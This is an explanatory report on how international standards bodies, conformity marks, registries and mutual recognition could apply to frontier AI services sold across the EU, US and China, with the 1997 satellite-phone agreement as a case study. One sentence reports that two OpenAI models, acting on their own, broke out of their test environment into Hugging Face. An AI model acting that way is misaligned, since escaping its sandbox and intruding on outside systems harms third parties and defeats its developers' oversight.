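# International technical standards, marks and mutual recognition for cross-border AI services

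## What technical standards do for services that cross borders

International technical standards are published documents in which specialists from many countries agree how to build, describe or test something. A manufacturer that has passed checks against a shared standard in one country can often sell in another without starting the checks again. Governments and industry have added certificates, marks, public registers and agreements to accept each other's tests. They built most of this system for goods. AI services are newer and harder to fit into it, because a company can run a model in one country and sell access to it on the same day in almost every other, each with its own law.

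### One model in three markets

A company might run a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) in data centres in Canada and sell access over the internet to customers in the European Union, the United States and China. It would ship no goods and might have no staff in any of the three markets. In late 2026, it would face three quite different sets of rules.

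The EU has a single statute, the AI Act. It covers foreign providers if they supply the European market or if organisations in the EU use their output, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Act imposes documentation, copyright and security duties for general-purpose models but doesn't require an advance licence. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

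In the United States, the federal government asks AI developers to cooperate, while a few states impose duties. The federal approach is based on Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it.

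The state laws are more demanding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then. They must report incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois follows at the start of 2027 with similar duties plus independent audits, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

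It is unclear how long these state laws will stand. The federal government wants to override restrictive ones (Mulrenan, *Setting the standards for AI*, 2026). A bipartisan draft bill reported in June would displace state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By December, nobody had formally introduced it in Congress (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

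China has no comprehensive AI law, and it dropped one from its legislative agenda for 2025. Mulrenan reports that it regulates AI use by use, and its rules include mandatory labels on AI-generated content. The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A provider whose public service could sway opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, the filing works much like a licence to launch. The Measures also ban some political content and allow the regulator to have foreign services blocked if they do not comply.

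Many of these requirements overlap. The EU and the American states all want a written account of how the company manages severe risks and prompt notice when something goes wrong. The company could meet a good part of every request with one well-kept file of test results and procedures. It can handle different deadlines by working to the shortest one that applies to a given incident, though some regulators would then get a less detailed first report than a later deadline would have allowed.

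Differences in who and what the rules cover are harder to manage. New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenues above $500 million a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes "systemic risk" at a tenth of that computing power. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's heavier duties but fall outside New York's law. Washington's threshold depends on a secret test, so the company cannot tell whether it is covered without asking. China's depends on the service's likely effect on the public, regardless of the model's size.

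Direct conflicts, in which obeying one law means breaking another, are rarer. The company could follow Chinese content rules without breaking any European law by running a separately filtered version for China, though it would then no longer offer one product for everyone. Secrecy may cause more trouble. If American agencies share a classified assessment with the company, it may well not be free to give that assessment to the EU's AI Office, even if the office would find it useful.

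### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary products, such as electric kettles. A law might require that a kettle not shock its user or start a fire. These are *essential requirements*, the short list of results that a law demands while leaving the technical detail to standards. A *technical standard* is a published document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets out requirements or test methods. A kettle standard might give the maximum temperature of the handle, where to place the thermometer and how long to boil the water before taking the reading. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

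The maker then has to show that the kettle meets the requirements. Any procedure for doing this is called *conformity assessment*, and it can range from the maker's own signed declaration to laboratory tests and factory audits by an outside firm. Buyers and regulators need a reason to trust an outside laboratory, and *accreditation* is the formal confirmation that it is competent.

The symbol on the underside of the kettle is a *mark*. It shows that somebody has followed a stated procedure, and its worth depends on that procedure. The CE mark on a European kettle normally rests on the manufacturer's own declaration, while the UL mark common in North America means an outside certifier has tested samples. A *registry* is a public list of what has been approved, by whom and on what conditions, so a shopkeeper who doubts a mark can look the kettle up there. Under *mutual recognition*, one country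 accepts another's tests, certificates or approvals, so the maker does not have to repeat them for each market.

Some of these pieces already exist for frontier AI under other names. California's system is close to a declaration by the maker. The company designs its own safety practices and discloses the evidence, and the state checks what it has disclosed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, traces this approach to an earlier California policy study. Illinois's independent audits are closer to testing by an outside laboratory. New York's registration gives the state a list of the companies it supervises, but being on the list does not mean a company has passed any test. China's regulator publishes lists of services that have completed their filing, which makes its system the closest of these to a registry in the strict sense.

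Accreditation is mostly missing, and so is the separation of roles used in kettle testing, where one body writes the test and another carries it out. Under the federal order, the National Security Agency's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can then catch an error, and proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors. It acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money. The objection is stronger for a foreign government, which would have to rely on a result without seeing the test.

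### Identical rules, compatible rules, accepted checks

Governments that promise to "align" their rules may mean different things. They may want identical rules in every country. They may want compatible rules, where each country keeps its own law but a maker can satisfy all of them with one product design. Or they may want to accept each other's checks, so that a test in one country counts in another.

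Countries can easily have one of these without the others. Two countries with identical laws may still each insist on testing the kettle in their own laboratories, so the maker pays twice for the same test. Countries with different limits on handle temperature can accept tests from each other's laboratories, provided that each laboratory tests against the limit in the country of sale. Countries have never agreed on one household plug, so kettle makers fit different cords to much the same kettle.

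The American states are a small example of the first situation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) observes that their three laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This similarity does not in itself oblige New York to accept an audit that a company commissioned for Illinois.

International bodies choose different aims. Sheehan (2025), in *Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit*, spoke as science and technology director of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries. He said that the OECD works for compatible legal frameworks rather than full harmonisation of AI rules, because its members have different histories and priorities. In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses worldwide, asks for regional standards identical to international ones wherever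 possible, for standards that give firms a common approach where laws differ, and for mutual recognition. These requests would need different agreements, because engineers in a standards committee can settle a test method, but only governments can promise to accept a foreign certificate.

### What changes when the product is a remote service

When a kettle arrives in a foreign market by container, a customs officer can open the container, look for the mark and send the shipment back, and an importer inside the country is legally responsible for the kettle. A laboratory can learn about all the kettles by testing one, because the factory makes them alike, and a kettle is essentially the same a year after purchase.

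The company in Canada sends no goods that customs officers could inspect, because its customers' questions and the model's answers cross the border as encrypted data. Regulators therefore act on the company or on the connection to it. The EU can base a fine on worldwide turnover, New York can sue a developer that fails to register, and China can block the service. Fines work well against a company with offices, customers and a reputation in the market, but if the company has no assets there, a regulator may only be able to block the service, a crude measure that determined users often get around.

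The service can also change daily. The company may replace the model, or alter the instructions, filters and tools around it, without changing the name or price. A customer may therefore learn little about the service in April from a certificate for the version that a laboratory tested in March. This gives regulators a choice they rarely face with a product such as a kettle. They can approve each version and face a constant queue of new ones, or approve the company's procedures for making changes and know less about what customers receive.

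The best argument for sharing checks between countries is that one model usually serves every market. If testers in London find a dangerous capability, the model has it in Seoul too, so a second country that repeats the whole test may learn very little. Filters, languages and labels vary between countries, as do the businesses that build their own products on the model. Countries could therefore rely on each other's test results for the shared model, but not for these local parts.

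Because the service runs on a single model, one large market's rules can also shape it everywhere if the company finds it cheaper to run one strict version than several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect". Peru and Vietnam have also modelled laws on the AI Act, but the lawyer Sönke Lund told Mulrenan that the effect is weakest in the United States and China, where the leading developers are. A provider cannot assume that complying with European rules will satisfy those two markets.

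AI models can also cause harm before they are sold. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. A check at the point of sale would have come too late, because the models did the damage during testing.

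### The claim that standards can bridge legal differences

The ICC argues that governments should write laws that specify outcomes and refer to international standards for the technical detail. A company can then use one set of procedures to satisfy many laws, even where those laws differ. Without such references, the ICC says, countries may write their own technical requirements, which add complexity and cost for businesses of every size. It adds that international standards can also make it easier for small and medium-sized firms to enter a market. The ICC represents the companies that would save money, which is a reason to test its claims but not to dismiss them.

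The paper acknowledges that standards have limits. They can explain how to meet a legal requirement but "cannot extend regulation", so they cannot fill gaps in the law. Committees work more slowly than the technology changes. Some participants use standards projects to push their own policy or trade interests. The EU has also commissioned its own standards for the AI Act, which may differ slightly from the international ones and create the duplication that the ICC wants to avoid.

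Sheehan was stricter, arguing that standards make legal frameworks compatible only if they rest on shared principles and definitions, including agreement on what an AI system is and what counts as an AI incident. Without these, standardisation could deepen the fragmentation. The OECD has had some success in establishing shared definitions. Its definition of an AI system informed the AI Act, American federal legislation and a Council of Europe treaty, and in February 2025 it published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. But New York's law has its own category of "critical safety incident", which depends partly on death or bodily injury, so a company would have to check each event against that wording regardless of the OECD's framework.

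The three-market example suggests where the claim is plausible. Incident reporting looks promising, because the EU and the American states want much the same information, and a common form with common definitions would save work. Thresholds are harder, since at least one jurisdiction would have to change a number already in its law, but all sides agree that severe risks matter and dispute only where to draw the line. The Chinese content rules are harder to reconcile because the governments have different goals, whereas kettle standards work across borders because every government wants to prevent electrocution. A standard could specify how to measure whether a model refuses political questions, but the EU and China would still disagree about which result counts as a pass.

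## How international bodies reach agreement

International bodies differ mainly in how much opposition they accept when they publish a text. Standards committees can approve a text over the objections of a sizeable minority. In the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, a single government can sometimes stop a text. In civil aviation, a majority can go ahead, but any state can opt out. In 2012, a treaty conference adopted a text that more than a third of the states present then declined to sign.

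### ISO and IEC committees

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards on subjects from screw threads to software. The members of each are national standards bodies, one per country. The two organizations shared a rulebook for years but added separate supplements to it. A single version took effect on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) had told its members in May.

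A country that wants to help write a standard joins the relevant committee as a participating member, while others may only observe. ISO/IEC (2026) set out these stages in the new rulebook:

| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to move on | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Usually a national body or a committee proposes a project | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and experts from at least five of them (four in small committees) | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
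| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | Consensus in the group | No fixed period |
| Committee | Members comment on the draft | Consensus, as judged by the chair | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | The same two tests | 6 weeks |
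| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | No further vote | Up to 6 weeks |

The standard ballots and comment periods alone add up to 38 weeks. A committee can save time by skipping the committee stage if its experts already agree, and by skipping the last vote if the enquiry draft passes without technical changes. Drafting usually takes much longer than voting. The central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though it can grant one extension of up to a year. Time that laboratories spend comparing their test results doesn't count towards the limit, which would help a committee working on test methods for AI. Even so, a frontier model could have several successors within three years, so a committee would do better to standardise a way of testing models than to set limits for a particular one.

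At the committee stage, the chair normally decides without a vote whether there is consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. A chair who is unsure can settle the matter with a two-thirds vote. The chair must listen to sustained opposition and try to resolve it, but the objectors have no veto. The committee's leaders also judge whether the objectors represent an important enough interest for their opposition to count. Objectors who lose can appeal.

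From the enquiry stage on, the decision depends on votes. Suppose that 30 participating members vote on a draft and no other country does. If 21 vote yes and 9 vote no, the draft has 70% in favour, which meets the two-thirds rule, but it fails because the 30% voting against exceeds the one-quarter limit. The one-quarter rule is always the stricter of the two when only participating members vote. With 30 voters, it allows seven objectors, while the two-thirds rule would allow ten.

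Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. If three of the nine objectors gave no technical comments, the result would become 21 to 6. Only 22% of the counted votes would be negative, and the draft would pass. A country that dislikes a draft for political reasons therefore has to find a technical argument against it for its negative vote to count.

Observers and other outsiders can help defeat a draft, but their votes cannot pass one that the participating members reject. If 24 participating members vote 15 to 9 in favour, the draft fails the first test with 62.5% support. It would still fail if 20 other countries all voted yes, even though only about 20% of all votes would then be negative.

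### Two approval routes at the ITU

The ITU's members include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to ITU's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024). Specialist study groups write its standards, which are called Recommendations. Under ITU's *Resolution 1* (2022), texts with policy or regulatory implications, such as those on charges or telephone numbering, normally take the "traditional" approval route. So do texts whose scope is in doubt. Purely technical texts take a faster "alternative" route. Approved Recommendations have the same status whichever route they took.

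On the technical route, the study group first agrees that a draft is ready. States and companies then have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises any issues beyond typing errors, the draft becomes a Recommendation without a vote. Otherwise, experts work through the comments, and the revised draft goes either to a three-week second review or to a study group meeting.

The meeting tries to reach a decision that nobody opposes. If it can't, the draft still passes unless two or more of the member states present oppose it. A company can therefore slow a text down, but only states can stop it at this point. ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023) gives these steps in a draft revision of the rules, and the final edition left the process unchanged (ITU, 2024). Any state at the meeting can also move a text to the regulatory route by declaring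 that the text has policy implications.

A draft on the regulatory route has to pass two stages. The ITU first asks administrations, the government departments that act for their states, whether the study group may consider the draft for approval. At least 70% of those that reply with a position must say yes. The draft is then approved at the meeting only if no state's delegation opposes it. A delegation with milder doubts can abstain or have a note of its reservations appended to the Recommendation, and one that needs instructions from home can ask for four more weeks. If ten states say yes and four say no at the first stage, the draft goes forward, but any one of the four can still block it at the meeting.

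Draft Recommendation Q.5057 failed at the first stage of approval in July 2026. It set out technical requirements for a global registry of the identity numbers that manufacturers give to mobile phones. Counterfeiters sometimes reprogram these numbers. ITU's *TSB Circular 125* (2026) explains that network operators can already spot a number in the wrong format, and that central registers can find one already in use. But if the false number looks valid and no other phone is using it, only the manufacturers' records can show that it never belonged to a genuine phone. Some countries keep national registries of such records, but these do not solve the problem for imported phones.

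The project entered the ITU's work programme in October 2023 with supporters from ten countries, including India, Ghana, Nigeria and Indonesia, according to the ITU's *Technical requirement and implementation strategy for Global International Mobile Equipment Identity Registry*. The study group judged the draft ready in March 2026, and the ITU consulted governments from 1 April to 2 July. The ITU's *TSB Circular 151* (2026) then announced that the condition for considering the draft had not been met. More than 30% of the replies that took a position must therefore have opposed considering it at the meeting. The circular gives no reply count or reasons, so it is unclear whether governments objected to the design, to the idea of a global registry or to the ITU's involvement in one.

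A related text, Q.5055, did better. It covers central registers, commonly run by individual countries, that help operators check phones in use. ITU records show that it began on the technical route in May 2024 and that the study group moved it to the regulatory route in February 2025. The group approved it in March 2026, according to ITU's *TSB Circular 124* (2026). Governments may accept a common design for registers under national control more readily than a registry they have to share. Two texts are too few to establish this, but if true, it would matter for a global registry of AI models, whose members would also have to agree on who holds the records.

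Most texts do not face these hurdles. At the July meeting, the same study group approved no texts on the regulatory route but put forward 17 drafts on the technical one, according to ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting (Geneva, 14-22 July 2026)* (2026).

### Adoption with an opt-out

In civil aviation, it is much harder for a minority of states to stop a rule. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, keeps its technical rules on matters such as pilot licences and aircraft airworthiness in annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944. Under Article 90 of the convention, ICAO's Council of a few dozen elected states adopts an annex or amendment by a two-thirds vote. The text takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council decides, unless a majority of all member states (97 of 193) register their disapproval before then.

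A state that cannot or does not want to apply a rule can file a *difference*, a notice that its own practice departs from the international one. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires the state to file immediately, or within 60 days of adoption for an amendment to an existing standard. ICAO then informs the other members. "Standard" has a stronger meaning here than in ISO or IEC, because states are expected to comply with a standard in an annex to the convention unless they have filed a difference. The annexes also contain recommended practices, which are weaker.

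A government that opts out of an international standard can keep its own rule at home but cannot force other countries to accept the results. If an aircraft falls short of an international airworthiness standard, Article 39 requires a note of the shortfall on its certificate, and pilots' licences work in a similar way. Under Article 40, the aircraft or pilot then needs each foreign state's permission to enter.

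UN vehicle regulations also combine majority votes with opt-outs, a method that could suit AI rules that most states want but a few cannot accept. However, an aircraft has to land somewhere, so the receiving state has an obvious point at which to refuse it, while a remote AI service has no equivalent point.

### Treaty conferences and the failure of 2012

At a treaty conference, governments negotiate a text that will bind those that accept it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a conference adopts a text by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The ITU's general rules require only a simple majority of the delegations present and voting, though its conferences try to avoid votes. Under either rule, a state that loses the vote can still refuse to sign or ratify the treaty.

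In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on international telephone and other telecommunication services. The ITU's secretary-general had said beforehand that the conference would work by consensus, not by voting. The delegates soon divided over the internet, which had hardly mattered in 1988. Russia, China and many Arab and African states wanted governments and the ITU to have a larger role in it. The United States, most European countries, Japan and others wanted to keep the internet out of the treaty.

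The objectors feared that governments would use new articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages to justify filtering what people could read. The treaty's supporters could point out that its opening article excluded content. A separate, non-binding resolution on the internet added to the objectors' suspicion. The final dispute was over a sentence in the preamble giving states a right of access to international telecommunication services. Iran called for a vote, and the sentence passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions.

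Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the revised treaty, 89 did so. It took effect in 2015 for the states that had accepted it. The others stayed with the 1988 version, which also continues to govern relations between the two groups. The delegates had also agreed on less divisive matters, such as clearer prices for mobile roaming, but the countries that rejected the treaty are not bound by those provisions either. They might have accepted a separate text on roaming.

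The disagreement has continued. An ITU expert group on the regulations held its last meeting in January 2026. Belarus, Tajikistan, two Russian telecoms companies, the RCC (a regional body of communications administrations from former Soviet countries) and others submitted proposals on how to proceed with a revision, according to the RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026). According to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*, a group of African countries proposed changes to how the ITU reviews the regulations on 7 November, two days before the ITU's four-yearly governing conference opened in Doha. Governments also argued in 2026 about how far the ITU's mandate extends to AI.

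### Drafting for different legal systems

One way for drafters of international texts to avoid such a split is to require an outcome and let each country choose the legal means. For example, a text could require that authorities be able to have a dangerous AI model withdrawn within a day. One country might rely on court orders and another on licence conditions. But regulators may interpret the outcome differently, and a company may not find out until one of them objects. A shared test method reduces this risk, but agreeing on one means negotiating some of the detail the drafters had hoped to avoid.

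Drafters can also offer options. The phone registry gained options while the study group worked on it. In an earlier description, participating nations would share the numbers of phones made on their territory, and the registry would list them. By April 2026, the registry could either hold such a list or query the manufacturers directly, and manufacturers could share the data themselves. More governments could presumably accept the later version, though still not enough of them. Options can also leave two systems that follow the same text unable to work together.

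National deviations let a country accept most of a text and record the parts it doesn't follow. Countries do this through "differences" in aviation and notes of reservation at the ITU, and many electrical standards list special conditions for particular countries. The text stays intact for everyone else, but a manufacturer has to check the list for each market, and a test report from one country may not cover the deviation in another.

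The parties can also choose a non-binding form, as governments did at a 1996 forum on satellite phones. In March 2026, the ITU study group turned a draft Recommendation on communications for air transport in cities into a Technical Report, according to ITU's notice. ISO/IEC also offer several lighter documents. A Technical Specification needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members voting but does not have to pass the one-quarter test. A Publicly Available Specification or a Technical Report needs only a simple majority. Both types of specification can contain requirements, and committees may publish competing ones on the same subject, so buyers and regulators may have to choose between them. A Technical Report may not contain requirements or even recommendations, so products cannot be certified against it.

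### What makes a standard international

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status but does not list the bodies that may write them. In 2000, the responsible WTO committee instead adopted six principles. ISO/IEC list them as transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and the development dimension.

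Transparency means that interested parties in all WTO members can learn about the work and comment in time. Openness means that relevant bodies from all members can take part without discrimination. Impartiality means that the process should not favour any supplier, country or region. An effective and relevant standard meets regulatory and market needs without distorting competition. Coherence means that standards bodies should not duplicate or contradict each other's work, and the development dimension means that they should help developing countries participate.

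These principles can decide legal disputes. In a 2012 case about American "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a dolphin-protection agreement among a group of states had not produced an international standard, partly because new states could join only by invitation. An AI standard written by a few invited governments or companies would be open to the same objection, however good its technical content.

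People can disagree about how much access the principles require. The ITU published a summary of Q.5057 and asked every member state for its view, but restricted the draft to users with an ITU account (ITU, 2026). A government could read and criticise the draft, while an outside researcher would have had to rely on the summary or ask a member for the text. The principles also do not require voting by country, so some American bodies whose members are companies or individual engineers argue that their standards are international too.

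### Who takes part

Critics say that companies and rich states dominate standards committees because they can pay people to attend and to write the drafts. Taking part is expensive, and the ISO/IEC rulebook counts membership dues, travel and the value of experts' time as part of the cost. Companies cannot vote in ISO or IEC, but many of the experts are company employees, and national bodies rely on the experts' knowledge when deciding how to vote.

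Attendance is uneven. The ITU study group that handled the phone registry had 196 delegates from 42 countries, about a fifth of the ITU's member states, at its July 2026 meeting. The group's vice-chairs from Kenya and Rwanda did not attend. In March, it had 192 delegates from 45 countries, according to ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting (Geneva, 3-11 March 2026)* (2026). Most countries were therefore absent, but determining whose wording ended up in the texts would require tracing individual proposals through successive drafts.

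Defenders reply that each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, and that the ITU's regulatory route gives every state at the meeting the power to object. Poorer countries can also set the agenda. Most supporters of the phone registry were developing countries, and an official from India's communications ministry chairs the study group.

Remote attendance has also lowered the cost of taking part. At another ITU study group's 2025 meeting in Tashkent, 243 of the 363 delegates attended only remotely, according to ITU's *Executive summary of the SG13 meeting* (2025). The new ISO/IEC rules encourage the countries that run committees to consider chairs from other countries. This could matter because the chair has the power to judge whether there is consensus.

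The defenders are more convincing about blocking a text than about writing one. A small country can vote against a draft it had no part in preparing, but its objections may come too late to change the basic approach. The registry's supporters got their idea onto the agenda and kept it there for more than two years, but could not get it adopted.

Even among rich countries, influence depends on more than money. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that firms do better in international standard-setting when their country's standards system gathers their views early and presents a common position. They found that this often gave European firms an advantage over American ones. If they are right, paying for delegates' flights will help poorer countries less than strengthening the national committees that brief those delegates.

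For frontier AI, the imbalance could be greater, because a few companies in a few countries have most of the relevant expertise. ISO and IEC can already let a project start with experts from fewer countries than usual when very few countries have the expertise. A committee without these companies would know less about how the models work, but relying on them too heavily would let them design the tests for their own products.

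## The satellite phone agreement of 1997 and its mark

In the mid-1990s, several companies were building satellite networks that could connect a handheld phone from almost anywhere on Earth. The ITU called these services global mobile personal communications by satellite, or GMPCS. Customers who took such a phone abroad could face different radio and customs rules in each country. Between 1996 and 1998, governments and companies negotiated a voluntary scheme through the ITU to make it easier to take the phones across borders. The scheme included a mark and a registry, which both still exist.

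### The problem at the border

Regulators commonly controlled radio equipment through *type approval*, in which approval of one sample design covers every identical unit. Each approval was valid only in the regulator's own country, and some countries also required a licence for each handset. ITU's *World Telecommunication Policy Forum Closes on Jubilant Note* (1996) reports that customs controls often taxed foreign satellite equipment or prohibited its use.

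Suppose a geologist bought a phone in Norway and took it to Brazil and Thailand for two weeks each. Both countries might demand a new test and a licence, even though the design had already passed in Norway. Few people would go through this for a short trip, so the geologist would probably leave the phone at home or carry it illegally.

This was a serious commercial problem for the operators, whose main selling point was that one phone would work everywhere. In ITU's *Policy and Regulatory Issues Raised by Global Mobile Personal Communications by Satellite*, the secretary-general reported that regulators wanted to be sure foreign phones would not interfere with other radio equipment or harm telephone networks.

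Developing countries also worried about money and control. Satellite calls could bypass the national telephone company and reduce its income. ITU's *Report on the Opinion 5 Group of Experts* (1998) notes that states typically require networks to route calls nationally, locate users and allow lawful interception. A phone that connected directly to a foreign company's satellite might avoid all of these controls.

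### Negotiating the memorandum

The ITU's governing Council chose satellite phones as the topic of the organisation's first World Telecommunication Policy Forum. The forum could adopt opinions but not binding rules. Much of the negotiating took place before the forum opened, when members sent in about 30 papers and an informal group of experts revised the draft opinions.

The forum met in Geneva from 21 to 23 October 1996. According to ITU's *Global Mobile Personal Communications by Satellite (GMPCS)* (2016), 129 member states and 70 companies and other non-state members attended. Ivanek, an engineer who was there, writes in *The World Telecommunication Policy Forum on GMPCS* that regulators from developed countries had few objections as long as the outcome was non-binding. Those from developing countries feared that the costs and the risks to sovereignty might outweigh the benefits. Ivanek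 found that the most sensitive issue was a draft memorandum of understanding. Parties sign such a memorandum to record what they intend to do, usually without binding themselves in law.

Delegates argued over the memorandum for much of the last day. Many wanted operators to give them data on traffic entering or leaving their countries so they could detect unauthorised calls. Others worried about commercial secrets and personal privacy. The delegates settled on an article under which operators would supply the data in confidence. They also relaxed the timetable and offered the draft for comment without committing anyone to it.

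An informal group of governments and companies finished the text on 14 February 1997. The final version, in ITU's *Memorandum of Understanding to Facilitate Arrangements for Global Mobile Personal Communications* (1997), is softer than the October draft, in ITU's *Policy and Regulatory Issues Raised by the Introduction of Global Mobile Personal* (1996). The group replaced the conventional treaty words "Parties" and "shall" with "Signatories" and "will". It also added an opening line on each state's sovereign right to regulate its telecommunications. Operators now had to provide "appropriate data" on traffic instead of "the best available traffic data".

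About 32 countries, companies and professional organisations signed the memorandum at the start, according to RCR Wireless' *ITU Forms MoU for Satellites*. They included AT&T, Samsung and the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. Signing committed them to very little, because the memorandum mostly listed subjects they would make arrangements on later. ITU's *MoU & Arrangements* describes its terms as "non-contractual and non-legally binding".

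The signatories spent the next eight months on the details. In April, the European Commission's *Type Approval and Marking* (1997) listed open questions, including whether a global mark had any legal basis and whether a few regional marks would be more feasible. In July, Olekambainei circulated a working text in *Note by the Chairman* (1997). It ruled out a single approval procedure in the short term because administrations worked under different legal regimes. In October 1997, the group agreed on the final text, known as the Arrangements, which kept this point. It made mutual recognition the practical aim and left a single procedure as a longer-term hope.

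The group also needed a depositary, the official keeper of the documents. In *Secretary-General's Remarks Special Information Session on GMPCS- and gTLD-MoUs* (ITU, 1997), the ITU's secretary-general, Pekka Tarjanne, told Council members that he had already agreed on his own initiative to act as depositary. The Council accepted a supporting role for the ITU that year, provided that the ITU recovered its full costs (ITU, 1997). Operators and manufacturers, not administrations, would pay.

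In May 1998, the Council formally made the secretary-general depositary and keeper of the registry. It also let manufacturers use the letters "ITU" in the mark, on the understanding that the ITU would be protected from liability for that use.

### What the Arrangements cover

The Arrangements distinguish between carrying a phone into a country, using it there and selling it there. A country can let visitors carry a phone without letting them use it, so a traveller passing through can keep the device. A company that wants to sell phones in a country still has to meet that country's technical rules and pay any import duty.

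ITU's *Global Mobile Personal Communications by Satellite* (1998) reproduces the full text, which has only three essential requirements. The phone must be safe. It must be electromagnetically compatible, meaning broadly that it works alongside other electronic equipment without disturbing it. It must also use radio spectrum and satellite orbits effectively, without causing harmful interference. The term "essential requirements" came from the EU product law behind the CE mark. The list leaves out call quality, price and content. Almost every regulator already wanted these results, which probably made the list easy to accept.

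Each administration decides how a manufacturer must prove compliance. It can accept tests against ITU Recommendations or against regional or national standards, and under the Arrangements it should also consider accepting the manufacturer's own declaration. The ITU has published two Recommendations, M.1343 and M.1480, as a common technical basis. Administrations are "encouraged" to accept each other's type approvals without further tests, but they may first require a separate mutual recognition agreement.

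The Arrangements recommend that countries stop requiring a separate licence for each phone, and instead exempt the phones or issue one general licence for a category. For this, the phone must meet the essential requirements and use frequencies that the country has set aside for it, and the country must have authorised the satellite service if its law requires that. The operator must also keep control of the phone's transmissions, because it is safer for a regulator to give up control over individual phones if somebody can still switch them off.

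The customs provisions call for lower duties on satellite phones and for treating a visitor's phone as a personal belonging. Telecoms ministries and regulators do not usually control customs, so the Arrangements call on them only to recommend these changes to the authorities that do. The text gives no role to intelligence and security services, which often object most strongly to satellite phones.

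Governments received some powers in return. Operators must provide traffic data in confidence to any authorised national authority that asks, and help it identify unauthorised traffic. The data normally excludes confidential customer information, although national law can require it. Operators must also take steps to prevent use of their service in countries that have not authorised it. These duties gave regulators an influence over foreign companies that they could not get by inspecting phones at an airport. AI providers could similarly restrict access by country.

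Regulators could also use licensing to press operators to sign. The ITU's expert group advised developing countries to make sure that an operator had signed the memorandum, and included this in its suggested contents for a licence application. If a country followed the advice, signing would in practice be a condition of entering its market, although the memorandum remained voluntary.

### How a phone gets the mark

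A registration consists almost entirely of letters. Suppose a manufacturer has designed a new phone for one satellite network and obtained type approval in Norway.

The network's operator writes to the ITU's secretary-general to confirm that it has implemented the Arrangements and will connect only phones it has authorised. The operator also describes the network, lists the authorised phone types and names the companies that sell the service, with the areas they cover.

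The manufacturer sends a second letter promising to market only phones that comply and listing the technical requirements the new phone meets. A manufacturer registering for the first time must also sign the memorandum and an agreement on using the ITU's name.

In the third letter, the Norwegian administration gives the model number and date of approval, lists the requirements behind the approval and explains how it checked them, for example by relying on a laboratory's certificate. Approval by one administration is enough.

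The ITU checks that everyone has followed the procedure but does not test the phone. The secretary-general then acknowledges the letters, and the manufacturer may put the mark on the phone. The mark consists of the words "GMPCS-MoU", "ITU" and "Registry".

A further step determines where customers can use the phone. At the operator's request, the ITU sends copies of the letters to every administration and asks whether it has authorised phones on this network. An administration can reply that visitors may use the phones, that visitors may only carry them, or that further conditions apply. The registry publishes each country's answer. If Thailand had replied, the geologist could look up its answer before leaving.

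### The limits of the mark

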